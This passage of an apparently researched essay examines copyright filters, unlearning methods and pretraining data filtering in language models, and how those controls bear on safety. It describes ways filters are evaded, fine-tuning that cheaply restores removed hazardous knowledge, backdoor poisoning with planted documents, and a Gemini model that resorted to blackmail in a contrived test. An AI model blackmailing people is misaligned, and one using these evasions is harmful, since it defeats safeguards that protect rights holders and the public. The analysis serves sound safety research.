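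According to GitHub's current documentation, the software compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in total, with an index of every public repository on GitHub. GitHub also lists several limits. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and it is refreshed only every few months, so the filter can miss recent code. When suggestions appear as a programmer types, the reference feature checks only the accepted ones and does not recheck them after changes. Some Copilot products cannot block matches and only show references. GitHub says that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

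Google's Gemini models can stop partway through an answer and return the code RECITATION. Google Cloud describes such a response as "flagged for unauthorized citations", without specifying how much matching text triggers a stop. Google Cloud also says that Gemini is supposed to cite any web page it quotes at length in Google's cloud products. Programmers who use Google's coding assistant can choose to block suggestions that match a cited source.

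A Bloom filter can show that a sequence is in the index but not which work it came from. A developer therefore needs more than a Bloom filter to show sources or to check whether it has a license for the matching text. If a publisher signs a license, the developer would normally have to rebuild the filter without that publisher's works, because clearing their bits could also erase parts of other sequences.

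### What matching misses

Ippolito and colleagues showed early on that copied text can easily get past a filter that looks for exact matches. They turned on Copilot's blocking filter and tested it with well-known code from the video game *Quake* that quickly estimates one divided by a square root. When they typed the opening exactly as it appears in the original, the filter stopped Copilot from completing it. But when they put a comment symbol in front of each line or changed the variable names to French, Copilot produced the rest.

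More surprisingly, models needed no special prompting to get around MemFree, which blocks every exact match in its index. When the filter removed the next memorized token, a model often produced a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" instead of "and", then continued with the memorized text. After a single changed token, the rest of the passage is usually still the most probable continuation. A looser test that counted close resemblance found up to twice as many memorized passages as exact matching, although the researchers warned that it also makes mistakes.

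A model can be much more likely to produce a near copy of a passage than an exact one. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had a 0.07% chance of producing exactly but a 41% chance of producing within five small edits. Another passage, about Christopher Robin, had no chance of appearing exactly but a 64% chance of appearing within two edits, one of them a change in hyphenation. A filter that requires 50 matching tokens could miss both near copies. One that looks for ten-token sequences would probably catch them, but changing every tenth token would defeat it.

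A filter could tolerate scattered edits by measuring overlap instead. The news publishers use a similar method to identify their articles in OpenAI's data. PPC Land reports that the *Times* and the *Daily News* group seek judgment only on works where at least 80% of the three-word sequences also appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. If an editor changed every twentieth word of an article, 85% of its three-word sequences would survive, along with runs of 19 words. This rule would catch lightly edited copies that the standard deduplication techniques miss.

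Paraphrase is much harder to detect. Wahle (2026), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, found that the plagiarism checkers Turnitin and PlagScan often miss machine-paraphrased text, especially when more of the words have been replaced. People scored 78.4% on average at detecting such text, and a language model built for the task scored 73.4%. Those error rates would be a serious problem for software that has to check every answer. Matching also fails on translations, which share almost no wording with the original, even though an unauthorized translation of a novel can infringe.

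Software that compares meaning, as classifiers that screen for weapons content are meant to do, would catch more of these cases. But for copyright, it would also block many lawful answers, because anyone may restate the facts in a news story.

### What matching wrongly blocks

A matching filter compares wording, which doesn't show why someone is using a text, whether it is in the public domain, or whether the user wrote it. A critic quoting two lines of a poem can therefore trigger the same match as a website reprinting the whole poem.

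Developers have reported such problems on Google's forum. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas was trying to translate or modify material from a personal website when Gemini stopped and cited that website as the source. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, Martin_Phee had processed about 24,000 documents, freely available on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, when many of them suddenly began to trigger recitation stops. Daniel, whose software handles legal documents, asked whether frequent stops could make Google treat ordinary use as abuse. These are individual complaints, so they do not show how often the filter makes mistakes.

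Halas was told that there was no way to bypass the check, but that a higher temperature might help. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. More randomness can prevent a match, but it is a poor solution for someone who needs an accurate translation or the exact wording of a contract. A filter could instead exempt text that the user supplied in the prompt, which would usually carry little copyright risk because the user already has the text.

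With shorter sequences, the filter catches more copying but also blocks more common phrases. A developer that mainly fears lawsuits has a reason to accept more wrongful blocking, because a record company is much more likely to sue than a frustrated user.

### Near access-freeness

Some computer scientists have tried to replace matching with a mathematical limit on copying. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak started from the legal rule that a plaintiff must prove both access to the work and substantial similarity. They proposed comparing a model with one that never had access. In its strictest form, their definition requires that for every protected work C and every output y,

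p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, p is the model in use, and safe_C is a model trained without the work C. The number k, which can differ from prompt to prompt, limits how much more likely access to C can make an output. If safe_C would produce a passage about once in a quadrillion attempts and k is 10, then p could produce it at most about once in a trillion.

One way to meet the definition is to split the training data into two parts, with each work in only one part, and train a model on each. A combined model then gives an output a high probability only if both models do. If only the first model trained on a novel, the second gives the novel's exact sentences a low probability, so the combined model does too.

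*Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) introduced a version called CP-Fuse, which combines the two models at every token:

log p(next token) = α log p₁(next token) + β log p₂(next token) + constant

The software adjusts α and β to keep the text generated so far about equally probable under both models. If a passage starts to become much more probable under one model, which suggests memorization, the software gives the other model more weight. The researchers tested this on models deliberately trained until they memorized their data. In the published examples, a single such model copied its training text, while CP-Fuse produced reasonable new text. An earlier method of combining the models reproduced substantially more memorized text than CP-Fuse did.

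CP-Fuse must run two models for every token, which would be expensive for a large chatbot. It also assumes that developers can keep each work in only one part of the data, an assumption that *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) discusses in an appendix. A famous chorus will almost certainly end up in both parts. If both models memorize it, balancing them does not prevent copying.

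Aloni Cohen raises a more basic objection in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proving that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still enable verbatim copying. The definition limits the model's response to each prompt, but not what a user can assemble from many. Suppose a model that never saw a certain passage would guess each next word correctly half the time. With k equal to 1, the model in use may be twice as likely to give the correct word, so it can give it every time. A user who asks for one word at a time can then collect a 50-word passage with certainty, although the model that never saw it would have less than one chance in a quadrillion of producing it. Cohen also shows that a single prompt can enable verbatim copying if it draws on the work's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

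His alternative covers everything a user does, and starts from an imaginary "clean room" in which the model has had no access to the work. A user is blameless if their chance of copying the work there is at most a small number β. A training method protects blameless users if their chance of copying the work with the real model is at most another small number, κ. The user who asks for one word at a time is blameless, because this would almost never produce the passage in the clean room. The real model would produce it every time, so its training method fails Cohen's test.

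The guarantee does not cover someone who pastes in a chapter and asks the model to repeat it, because that person would copy the chapter in the clean room too. The Munich court drew a similar distinction between OpenAI's riddle and GEMA's simple questions. Cohen's definition is more convincing than near access-freeness, but it is hard to satisfy because his proof relies on differential privacy and perfectly deduplicated data.

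### When the weights leave the company

When a company publishes its model's weights, users can remove both the filter and the system instructions. CP-Fuse doesn't help either, because someone with both of the models it combines could run only the one that memorized the text. Refusal training stays with the model, but further fine-tuning can undo it. Even if the weights stay private, a perfect filter would not be a defense against a claim like GEMA's that the model itself is a copy.

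## Removing memorized text after training

Unlearning is meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never trained on a particular work. It might help where a filter can't, because it changes the model's weights. So far, researchers can make a model much less likely to recite a text, but they have trouble showing that the text is gone.

### A model that never trained on the work

In the strict sense, unlearning succeeds if nobody could distinguish the changed model from one that the developer had retrained from scratch without the work. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely, give the formal version. Call the training data D and the part to be forgotten F, the forget set. Unlearning is exact if

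Unlearn(Train(D), F) ~ Train(D without F)

where ~ means that both procedures produce each possible model with the same probability. The definition compares probabilities because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference:

Dist(Unlearn(Train(D), F), Train(D without F)) ≤ τ

Here Dist is a chosen measure of distance between the two sets of possible models, based on either their weights or their behavior, and τ is the tolerance.

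By this standard, the model can keep what it would have learned from other sources. A model retrained without the *Harry Potter* novels would still learn from reviews and encyclopedia articles that Harry is a wizard, so one that answers every question about him with gibberish also fails. The standard can also be stricter than copyright law, which doesn't protect skills. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trained a model on someone else's worked math solutions without permission. Under their definition, the model would have to lose any general math skill it gained only from those solutions.

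Retraining would meet the standard by definition, but it is expensive. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) note in *Who's Harry Potter?* that Meta needed more than 184,000 GPU-hours, or 21 years on a single chip, to pretrain Llama 2 7B, which is a small model. A developer could collect many claims and retrain once for all of them. Some training procedures divide up the data in advance so that a deletion affects only part of the model. But Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer can't apply such a procedure to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way.

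Even a company willing to pay for retraining has to decide what to leave out. If it removes only the text of a novel, the model can still learn famous passages from quotations, and the plot from summaries and fan fiction. If it removes everything that mentions the novel, it also removes lawful criticism. Bogen and colleagues illustrate the problem with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because people openly licensed their own photographs of the character, taken at places such as Disney World.

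### How approximate unlearning works

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the goal of training by adjusting the weights to make the tokens of the forget set less likely. Because a probability can always get smaller, the procedure has no natural stopping point. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that with this method a model's general usefulness quickly drops to zero and it begins to produce gibberish, which they call "catastrophic collapse".

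Their alternative, NPO, comes from a method for training chatbots on human preferences, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO treats the text to be forgotten as a worse answer with no better one beside it. Developers usually add a second term to protect everything else, so the training program minimizes

L(θ) = (2/β) × E_F[log(1 + (P_θ(y|x) / P₀(y|x))^β)] − λ × E_R[log P_θ(y|x)]

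P_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model being changed gives to the text y after the prompt x, and P₀(y|x) is the same probability under the original model. E_F and E_R are averages over the forget set and the retain set, which is a sample of text that the model should still handle well. The first term falls as text in the forget set becomes less likely than it was under the original model. The second term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and λ sets its weight.

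The number β controls how soon NPO's push to forget weakens. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, and β is 0.1, a common choice. At first, NPO pushes the model to forget the passage exactly as hard as gradient ascent does. When the average probability per token has fallen to about 0.62, the whole passage is ten billion times less likely than before, and NPO pushes only about 18% as hard as gradient ascent would.

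A third approach changes the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and choosing a token. The best-known version, RMU, distorts these numbers when the prompt concerns the targeted subject, so that later stages of the model receive little usable information. Its developers designed it to remove dangerous knowledge, not memorized text such as novels.

None of these methods is designed to reproduce the retrained model directly, and there may be a limit on how close they can get. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves, in a simplified linear setting, that when two models are trained on the same data in different orders, gradient ascent makes them diverge exponentially fast. After enough steps, they can't both match the retrained model. The theorem doesn't settle what happens in large language models, which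 are not linear.

### Early tests on *Harry Potter*

Eldan and Russinovich, at Microsoft, made the first well-known attempt to remove a copyrighted work from a model. They wanted Llama 2 7B to respond as if it had never been trained on the *Harry Potter* books. They used GPT-4 to compile about 1,500 names and phrases distinctive to the series, each with a generic substitute, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They put the substitutes into the text and recorded which words the original model then predicted. They also trained a second copy of the model further on the books, and lowered the scores of words that were more likely under this copy than under the original. Finally, they trained the original model to make the resulting generic predictions when given the real text.

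This took about one GPU-hour. When asked to name Harry Potter's two best friends, the new model generated "a talking cat and a dragon". On 300 prompts designed to reveal knowledge of the series, its familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its scores on seven general tests fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that their tests might miss knowledge that a more determined questioner could find, and they released the model so that others could try. The model retained the insult "Mudblood", and *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that it identified Harry Potter when asked in Russian. Another response, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), calls removing Harry Potter "harder than reported" in its subtitle. The experiment was also the wrong test for copyright purposes, because its prompts tested for names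 and plot details, which reviewers may discuss freely, and not for long copied passages.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning, tested for copied text directly. They proposed six criteria:

1. the model doesn't reproduce the text word for word;
2. it can't answer questions that depend on the text;
3. nobody can tell from its behavior that the text was in the training data;
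4. it still performs well on material it was supposed to keep;
5. the method works when there is a lot of text to remove;
6. it keeps working when requests arrive one after another.

The researchers began with a model that had not trained on the *Harry Potter* books and fine-tuned it on the books and a fan encyclopedia. They fine-tuned a second copy on the encyclopedia alone, as a substitute for full retraining that needs less compute. Then they applied eight unlearning methods to the first copy. The scores below measure overlap with the correct text or answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

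| Model | Exact text of the books | Questions about the books | Questions about the encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO plus training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO, held close to the original model on the retain set | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |

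The zeros are failures, since the goal was to match the second row. The last version of NPO came close on the first two measures but lost about 40% of the encyclopedia knowledge it should have had. This test is demanding because the encyclopedia covers the same characters and spells as the novels, so the result doesn't mean that the model became 40% worse at everything.

A version of Eldan and Russinovich's method did badly, scoring 55.7 on questions about the books. But this version left out the substitute names, and the original paper had reported that the method barely worked without them.

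In further tests on news articles, performance on the retained material generally fell when there was more text to remove, and also as the researchers made four removal requests in a row. This would be a serious problem for a company facing a list of works as long as the one in the *Bartz* settlement.

### Better methods and harder tests

Unlearning methods have improved since then. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of them on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget facts about some of 200 invented authors. Each method got 27 tuning trials. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, scored 0.32 for forgetting, close to the retrained model's 0.31, and lost no general usefulness. NPO scored 0.52, so it removed too much. RMU also forgot more than the retrained model, and its usefulness score fell to 0.61.

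However, statistical tests could still distinguish SimNPO's model from the retrained one, and combining the scores differently changed the ranking of the methods. TOFU consists of short questions and answers about fictional people, and a novel that a model has memorized from thousands of web copies may be much harder to remove.

Dorna and colleagues also tested whether the usual measurements can detect forgetting. They trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten and 30 on other data. If you picked one model from each group at random, an overlap score like the one in MUSE would be higher for the model trained on the facts about 79% of the time. Extraction strength, which is based on how much of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest, would be higher for that model about 92% of the time. A company that reported only overlap scores could therefore overstate how much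 it had removed.

Copyright also makes removal harder because infringement can go beyond exact copying. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model passed tests on the text it was meant to forget but could still reproduce material derived from it, such as fan fiction.

### When forgotten text comes back

Later changes to a model sometimes bring back text that had supposedly been removed, which suggests that the text never fully left the weights. In experiments described in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), further training on harmless text, such as passages about characters from the same novel, restored passages that the model had supposedly forgotten. *BLUR* (2025) found that this recovery is stronger when the new text overlaps more with the forgotten text.

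An unlearned model's recovery of a text after further training is weak evidence that the text was never fully removed, since any model can learn a text by training on it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore counts recovery as evidence only if it is faster than in a model that never trained on the material. Dorna and colleagues made that comparison and found that many of their unlearned models recovered faster, presumably because some trace of the text was still in the weights.

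Compression can have a similar effect. Companies often store weights with fewer digits so that a model runs faster and on cheaper hardware. Unlearning may change each weight only slightly, and rounding can cancel the change. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama model with eight billion weights. Storing each weight in 8 bits did no harm, but storing it in 4 bits brought forgotten content back, even in models that had passed the tests before compression.

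The evidence on compression is mixed. In Dorna and colleagues' experiments, overlap scores hardly changed at 4 bits, although statistical tests for traces of training data were much less stable. Two newer methods also withstand compression better. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports substantially more durable forgetting on MUSE when the unlearning procedure accounts for the later rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method kept memorization of both the news articles and the books low at 4 bits. This weakness may therefore be fixable, and in the meantime developers can test the compressed version they sell.

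A company that keeps its weights private controls most of what happens to them after unlearning. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compress it or train it further, often for reasons unrelated to copyright, and either change can undo the unlearning. Unlearning is therefore least dependable for open-weight models, which need it most because they have no external filter to block memorized text.

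### Removing data, suppressing outputs and obeying the law

Bogen and colleagues argue that people expect unlearning to do three different things: remove the influence of particular training data from the weights, stop a system from producing certain outputs, and satisfy a legal duty. Achieving one doesn't guarantee achieving either of the others.

A model trained to avoid a passage may still have the passage in its weights. Even a model retrained without the passage may produce something similar from quotations or imitations in the remaining training data. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, sorts unlearning methods by whether they aim at removal or suppression.

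Neither removal nor suppression matches copyright law very well. Courts decide case by case whether two works are substantially similar and whether a use is fair, and no algorithm can make those judgments for every output in advance. An unlearning method can't distinguish a parody from a pirated copy, so it may prevent both. Reliable suppression can even require keeping the protected material, because a filter needs some representation of Spider-Man to recognize him.

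Bogen and colleagues also argue that a company can't disprove copying by retraining its model without a songwriter's work and showing that the new model still produces a similar song. Other recordings or transcriptions of the song may have remained in the data. If the new model doesn't produce a similar song, that isn't conclusive evidence of copying either, since two training runs on identical data can produce different songs.

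These objections are stronger against the claim that unlearning makes a model legally compliant than against the more modest claim that it reduces copying. Russinovich and Salem (2025) make a good case for the second claim in *Obliviate*. Russinovich had earlier co-written the *Harry Potter* paper, which tried to erase a whole fictional world. The newer method tries to prevent only verbatim copying, so the model should still be able to discuss the books.

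Obliviate adapts the idea behind goldfish loss to a finished model. It selects every sixth token of a memorized text and trains the model to move probability away from that token and toward the next most likely alternatives. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions at the other positions close to what they were.

Russinovich and Salem first trained four small models to recite ten invented articles of about 380 words each. Their method then cut the longest match with an article from more than 360 words to four or five. It also reduced matches with excerpts from ten well-known books, nine of them out of copyright, to between two and five words. Scores on four general tests stayed within 1% of the original.

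These results are much better than those MUSE found for earlier methods, but the task was much smaller. The test covered ten excerpts, which is far less text than thousands of whole books. The researchers considered only ordinary use and accepted that a determined person might still recover the text. Like goldfish loss, the method alters only some tokens and leaves most of each passage in place.

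Obliviate could still be useful to a developer that has found a few songs in a finished model and wants to stop ordinary users from getting them. Even Bogen and colleagues think imperfect methods may have a place, and suggest that judges and regulators could ask whether a company made reasonable efforts rather than demand that a forbidden output never appear. Yoon and colleagues accept that suppression has practical uses, as long as researchers stop calling it unlearning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls unlearning a "pivotal technique" for problems including copyright compliance, but says the field is in its early stages.

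### Unlearning, retiring or retraining

No major developer appears to have announced unlearning a particular work because of a copyright claim, and no court appears to have ordered a developer to unlearn one. The Munich lyrics judgment, now on appeal, comes closest to such an order, because reliable unlearning would be one way to comply with it. The *Bartz* settlement required no change to any model.

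The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that companies never remove memorized text from trained models. A developer might remove a song during a routine update without announcing it, because an announcement could look like an admission that the song had been in the weights. A court would have trouble writing a precise removal order, because it would have to specify which copies and quotations count as the work, how to test for them, and whether the removal must survive compression and further training.

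Retiring the model is easier to verify. Once the company stops offering it, nobody can get anything more out of it except people who have already downloaded the weights, which the company can't recall. Companies often replace their models anyway, but business customers may have built products that depend on the old one. Retirement also doesn't affect damages for past copying.

The company can leave the memorized work out of the next model's training data. This costs far less than a special retraining run, because the company was going to train a new model anyway. It also doesn't have to show that a trace of the work has been removed from a trained model, provided it finds the copies on other sites. In the months before the new model is ready, a filter or a method like Obliviate could reduce copying by the old model.

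However, if the company builds the new model by training the old weights further, the new model may retain text the old one memorized. Synthetic data can also carry text across. If an older model outputs a song's lyrics while generating training data, those lyrics go into its successor's training set even if the company has blocked every lyrics site.

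## Whether the same controls help with safety

Developers could use many of the controls they built for copyright to limit dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more contagious. Whether this works depends on how much the controls reduce the risk and whether they hold up when someone tries to defeat them. Determined attackers matter less in copyright cases, because a court may well blame a user who breaks through a chatbot's safeguards to read a novel. Safety controls have to work against determined users, because someone who wants to build a weapon is unlikely to give up after one refusal.

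### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

Data selection has produced the most encouraging results. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Software first searched each document for terms on a blocklist and kept those with fewer than two, about 92% of the total. A small language model trained on labeled examples could then judge the rest, but for the main phase of training the researchers skipped this step and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, or 8.4% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training a model.

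The researchers tested the filtered models on the biology part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to weapons but harmless in itself. The benchmark has a known flaw in that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model can't compare the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear decline.

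The researchers then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected only after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on them, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that changes a finished model to scramble its processing of harmful text.

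The filtered models still answered questions well when the prompt included a paper's abstract that contained the answer. A filtered chatbot with web search could therefore look up what its training data left out. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using supplied abstracts this way, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right paper with a search tool could also read it without a model. That makes the weakness less serious, although a model might still explain the paper to a beginner.

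*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter by fine-tuning on 300 million tokens would cost less than $100 for someone who already had a suitable dataset. Getting the dataset may be harder, since making the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000.

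*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study at Anthropic, found a smaller effect from removing documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general tests. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. The unfiltered model was not far above chance, so the result is weak evidence about much more capable models. The researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

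They also found that a classifier can do well in testing and badly in use. A version based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at recognizing synthetic examples of weapons content, but adding it to the filter slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions, probably because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, welcomes Anthropic's similar conclusion but finds both findings hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results.

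Experiments that use medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject give very different impressions of how durable filtering is. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a filtered model with 1.8 billion weights did only as well on medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model with about one billion weights caught up after fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical text. These results are compatible because a model can need a great deal of computation to learn a subject from the text that a filter leaves behind, but little to learn it from the text the filter removed. Predicting medical text is probably also easier to relearn than answering specific questions, which may be why the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted fine-tuning for much longer.

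Maiwald and colleagues found the same weakness in models that predict protein sequences instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral tasks and left other tasks mostly unaffected, but fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored performance for at most about $80. Filtering greatly reduced the largest model's accuracy at predicting how mutations change proteins from the virus family that includes HIV, but barely reduced it for the family that includes influenza. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. These results make that a weak justification when the removed data is public.

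### Do copyright filters remove dangerous knowledge too?

A copyright filter selects text by owner, website or license, so it removes dangerous knowledge only by accident. Openly licensed collections such as the Common Pile contain many research papers and government documents, which are likely places to find technical detail about pathogens. A dataset with no copyright problems could contain more dangerous knowledge per token than an ordinary web crawl. However, Dongyang Fan and colleagues found that excluding major publishers reduced performance in biomedicine, so excluding them might remove some hazardous knowledge, along with much that doctors need.

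A developer with a pipeline that removes a publisher's pages from trillions of tokens can reuse it, adding a classifier that removes documents on a dangerous subject.

It is hard to know how many companies filter training data for safety. According to OpenAI's 2025 model card for an open-weight model, the company filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies avoid revealing details of pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright risk. If she is right, the lawsuits are making it harder for outsiders to evaluate a safety measure. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also reports that model cards often omit how much data a company filtered.

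Documents from 2026 are no more informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company's data cleaning included "deduplication and classification", but doesn't say what the classification removed. Anthropic also judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Any filtering therefore left the model with enough knowledge to give that help, and the company relies on safeguards around the model.

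The November *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs. In Beam's case, deduplication, a control against memorization, came before detection of specific harms.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, and Anthropic gives vetted users the version with looser safeguards. A company that sells laboratories a model with advanced biology knowledge has a commercial reason not to filter biology out of the training data. It might instead confine that knowledge to a part of the model that it can delete for everyone else.

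*Gradient Routing* (2024) tested this idea on virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They reserve some of the model's neurons and attention heads (which relate tokens to one another) for the dangerous subject. When a training document is about that subject, only the reserved weights change. The model trains on all other documents with the reserved part switched off, so it learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

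Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%. Restoring the biology knowledge took fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 13 million.

The main advantage of reserved weights over filtering is that they tolerate labeling mistakes. According to Shilov and colleagues, the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of the documents it should, but only 44% of the documents it flags are about the target subject. A higher threshold for flagging would keep more harmless biology in the training data but miss more dangerous documents. A missed document can change any weight in the model under ordinary filtering, but when weights are reserved for the subject, it tends to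 change mainly those, because they already handle the subject.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models with up to five billion weights. In one experiment they added a separate module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. One training run gave 16 combinations of modules, and deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject nearly as well as never training on that subject. When half the data had no labels, their method removed more knowledge than filtering did. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a related method for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. The method moves hazardous knowledge into subnetworks that a developer can remove.

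Anthropic, which collaborated on the research by Roland and colleagues, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any production model and may never do so. The tests measured how well models predict text, not whether they can help with practical tasks. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too closely tied to general knowledge to separate. Hacking is one example, because finding a security flaw is the first step in both exploiting and fixing it.

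This approach could also help with copyright. Shilov and colleagues cite work that used a similar technique to isolate memorized examples. A developer could in principle store both lyrics and virology knowledge in weights that can be removed.

### Source records against poisoning and hidden traits

An attacker can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular phrase triggers, by planting text on websites that developers crawl for training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 planted documents compromised models with 600 million to 13 billion weights to a similar degree, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If those documents averaged 1,000 tokens, they would make up about one millionth of the largest model's training data.

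If testing reveals a backdoor and the developer traces it to one document, they can use source records to find everything else from the same website or uploader and remove it all before the next training run. The records can't show that a document is poisoned. A digital fingerprint can reveal that a page changed between a safety check and the download.

A record kept only for copyright purposes would help less, because a respectable domain and a valid license don't show that a text is harmless. The EU's public summaries would hardly help, because they list at most the top 10% of crawled domains, and an attacker's 250 documents could come from any domain. Deduplication would reduce 250 identical documents to one, but an attacker could avoid that by varying the text.

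Records can also reveal test contamination, which happens when a benchmark's questions appear in the training data. A model might then do well on WMDP because it memorized the answers, and a developer could misjudge both the model's knowledge and the effect of a filter. Copyright software that finds newspaper articles in a training set can find test questions just as easily because their wording is known, though paraphrased questions are harder to find.

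Unwanted traits are harder to trace than memorized text. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal update from a Google DeepMind team, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a Gemini model that sometimes confused dates and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced both traits largely to the model that had written Gemini's fine-tuning examples. For some small sets of prompts, removing the examples did not remove the traits, but having a different model answer the same prompts did.

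A developer can run that kind of experiment only if it has recorded which model generated each example. A list of the models used, like the one in OpenAI's EU summary, isn't enough.

### Training methods and unlearning

Training methods that reduce memorization are poorly suited to keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model because most aim to preserve what the model learns from a text. A model trained with goldfish loss may be unable to recite a laboratory procedure but still learn its steps. Differential privacy could do more, since it limits the learning of rare facts. But it would suppress a rare fact about treating a disease just as much as one about spreading it, and the model would probably still learn a dangerous fact repeated in many papers.

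Unlearning techniques have partly moved in the other direction, from safety to copyright. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced the unlearning method RMU in 2024, together with the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge. RMU reduced one seven-billion-weight model's score on the benchmark's biology questions from about 64% to 31%, not far above chance, while its score on a general knowledge test fell by about one point.

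That is a larger drop than Anthropic's data filter achieved, but it is much less durable. Maiwald and colleagues cite several studies in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning restored the supposedly removed knowledge. Roland and colleagues tested another unlearning method, MaxEnt, and found that fine-tuning returned the model nearly to the level of one trained on all the data. They conclude that MaxEnt suppresses knowledge without removing it.

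Fragile unlearning may be good enough for copyright because few people would fine-tune a model to read song lyrics. It is riskier for dangerous knowledge in an open-weight model, because one skilled person can undo the unlearning and share the result with people who could not have done it themselves.

### Text matching and weapons classifiers

A matching filter could stop a model from reciting a particular dangerous paper. It might also catch the few hazards that have a standard written form, such as the published genome of a virus. It would miss dangerous instructions that had been reworded, so companies use classifiers trained to recognize the subject of a conversation.

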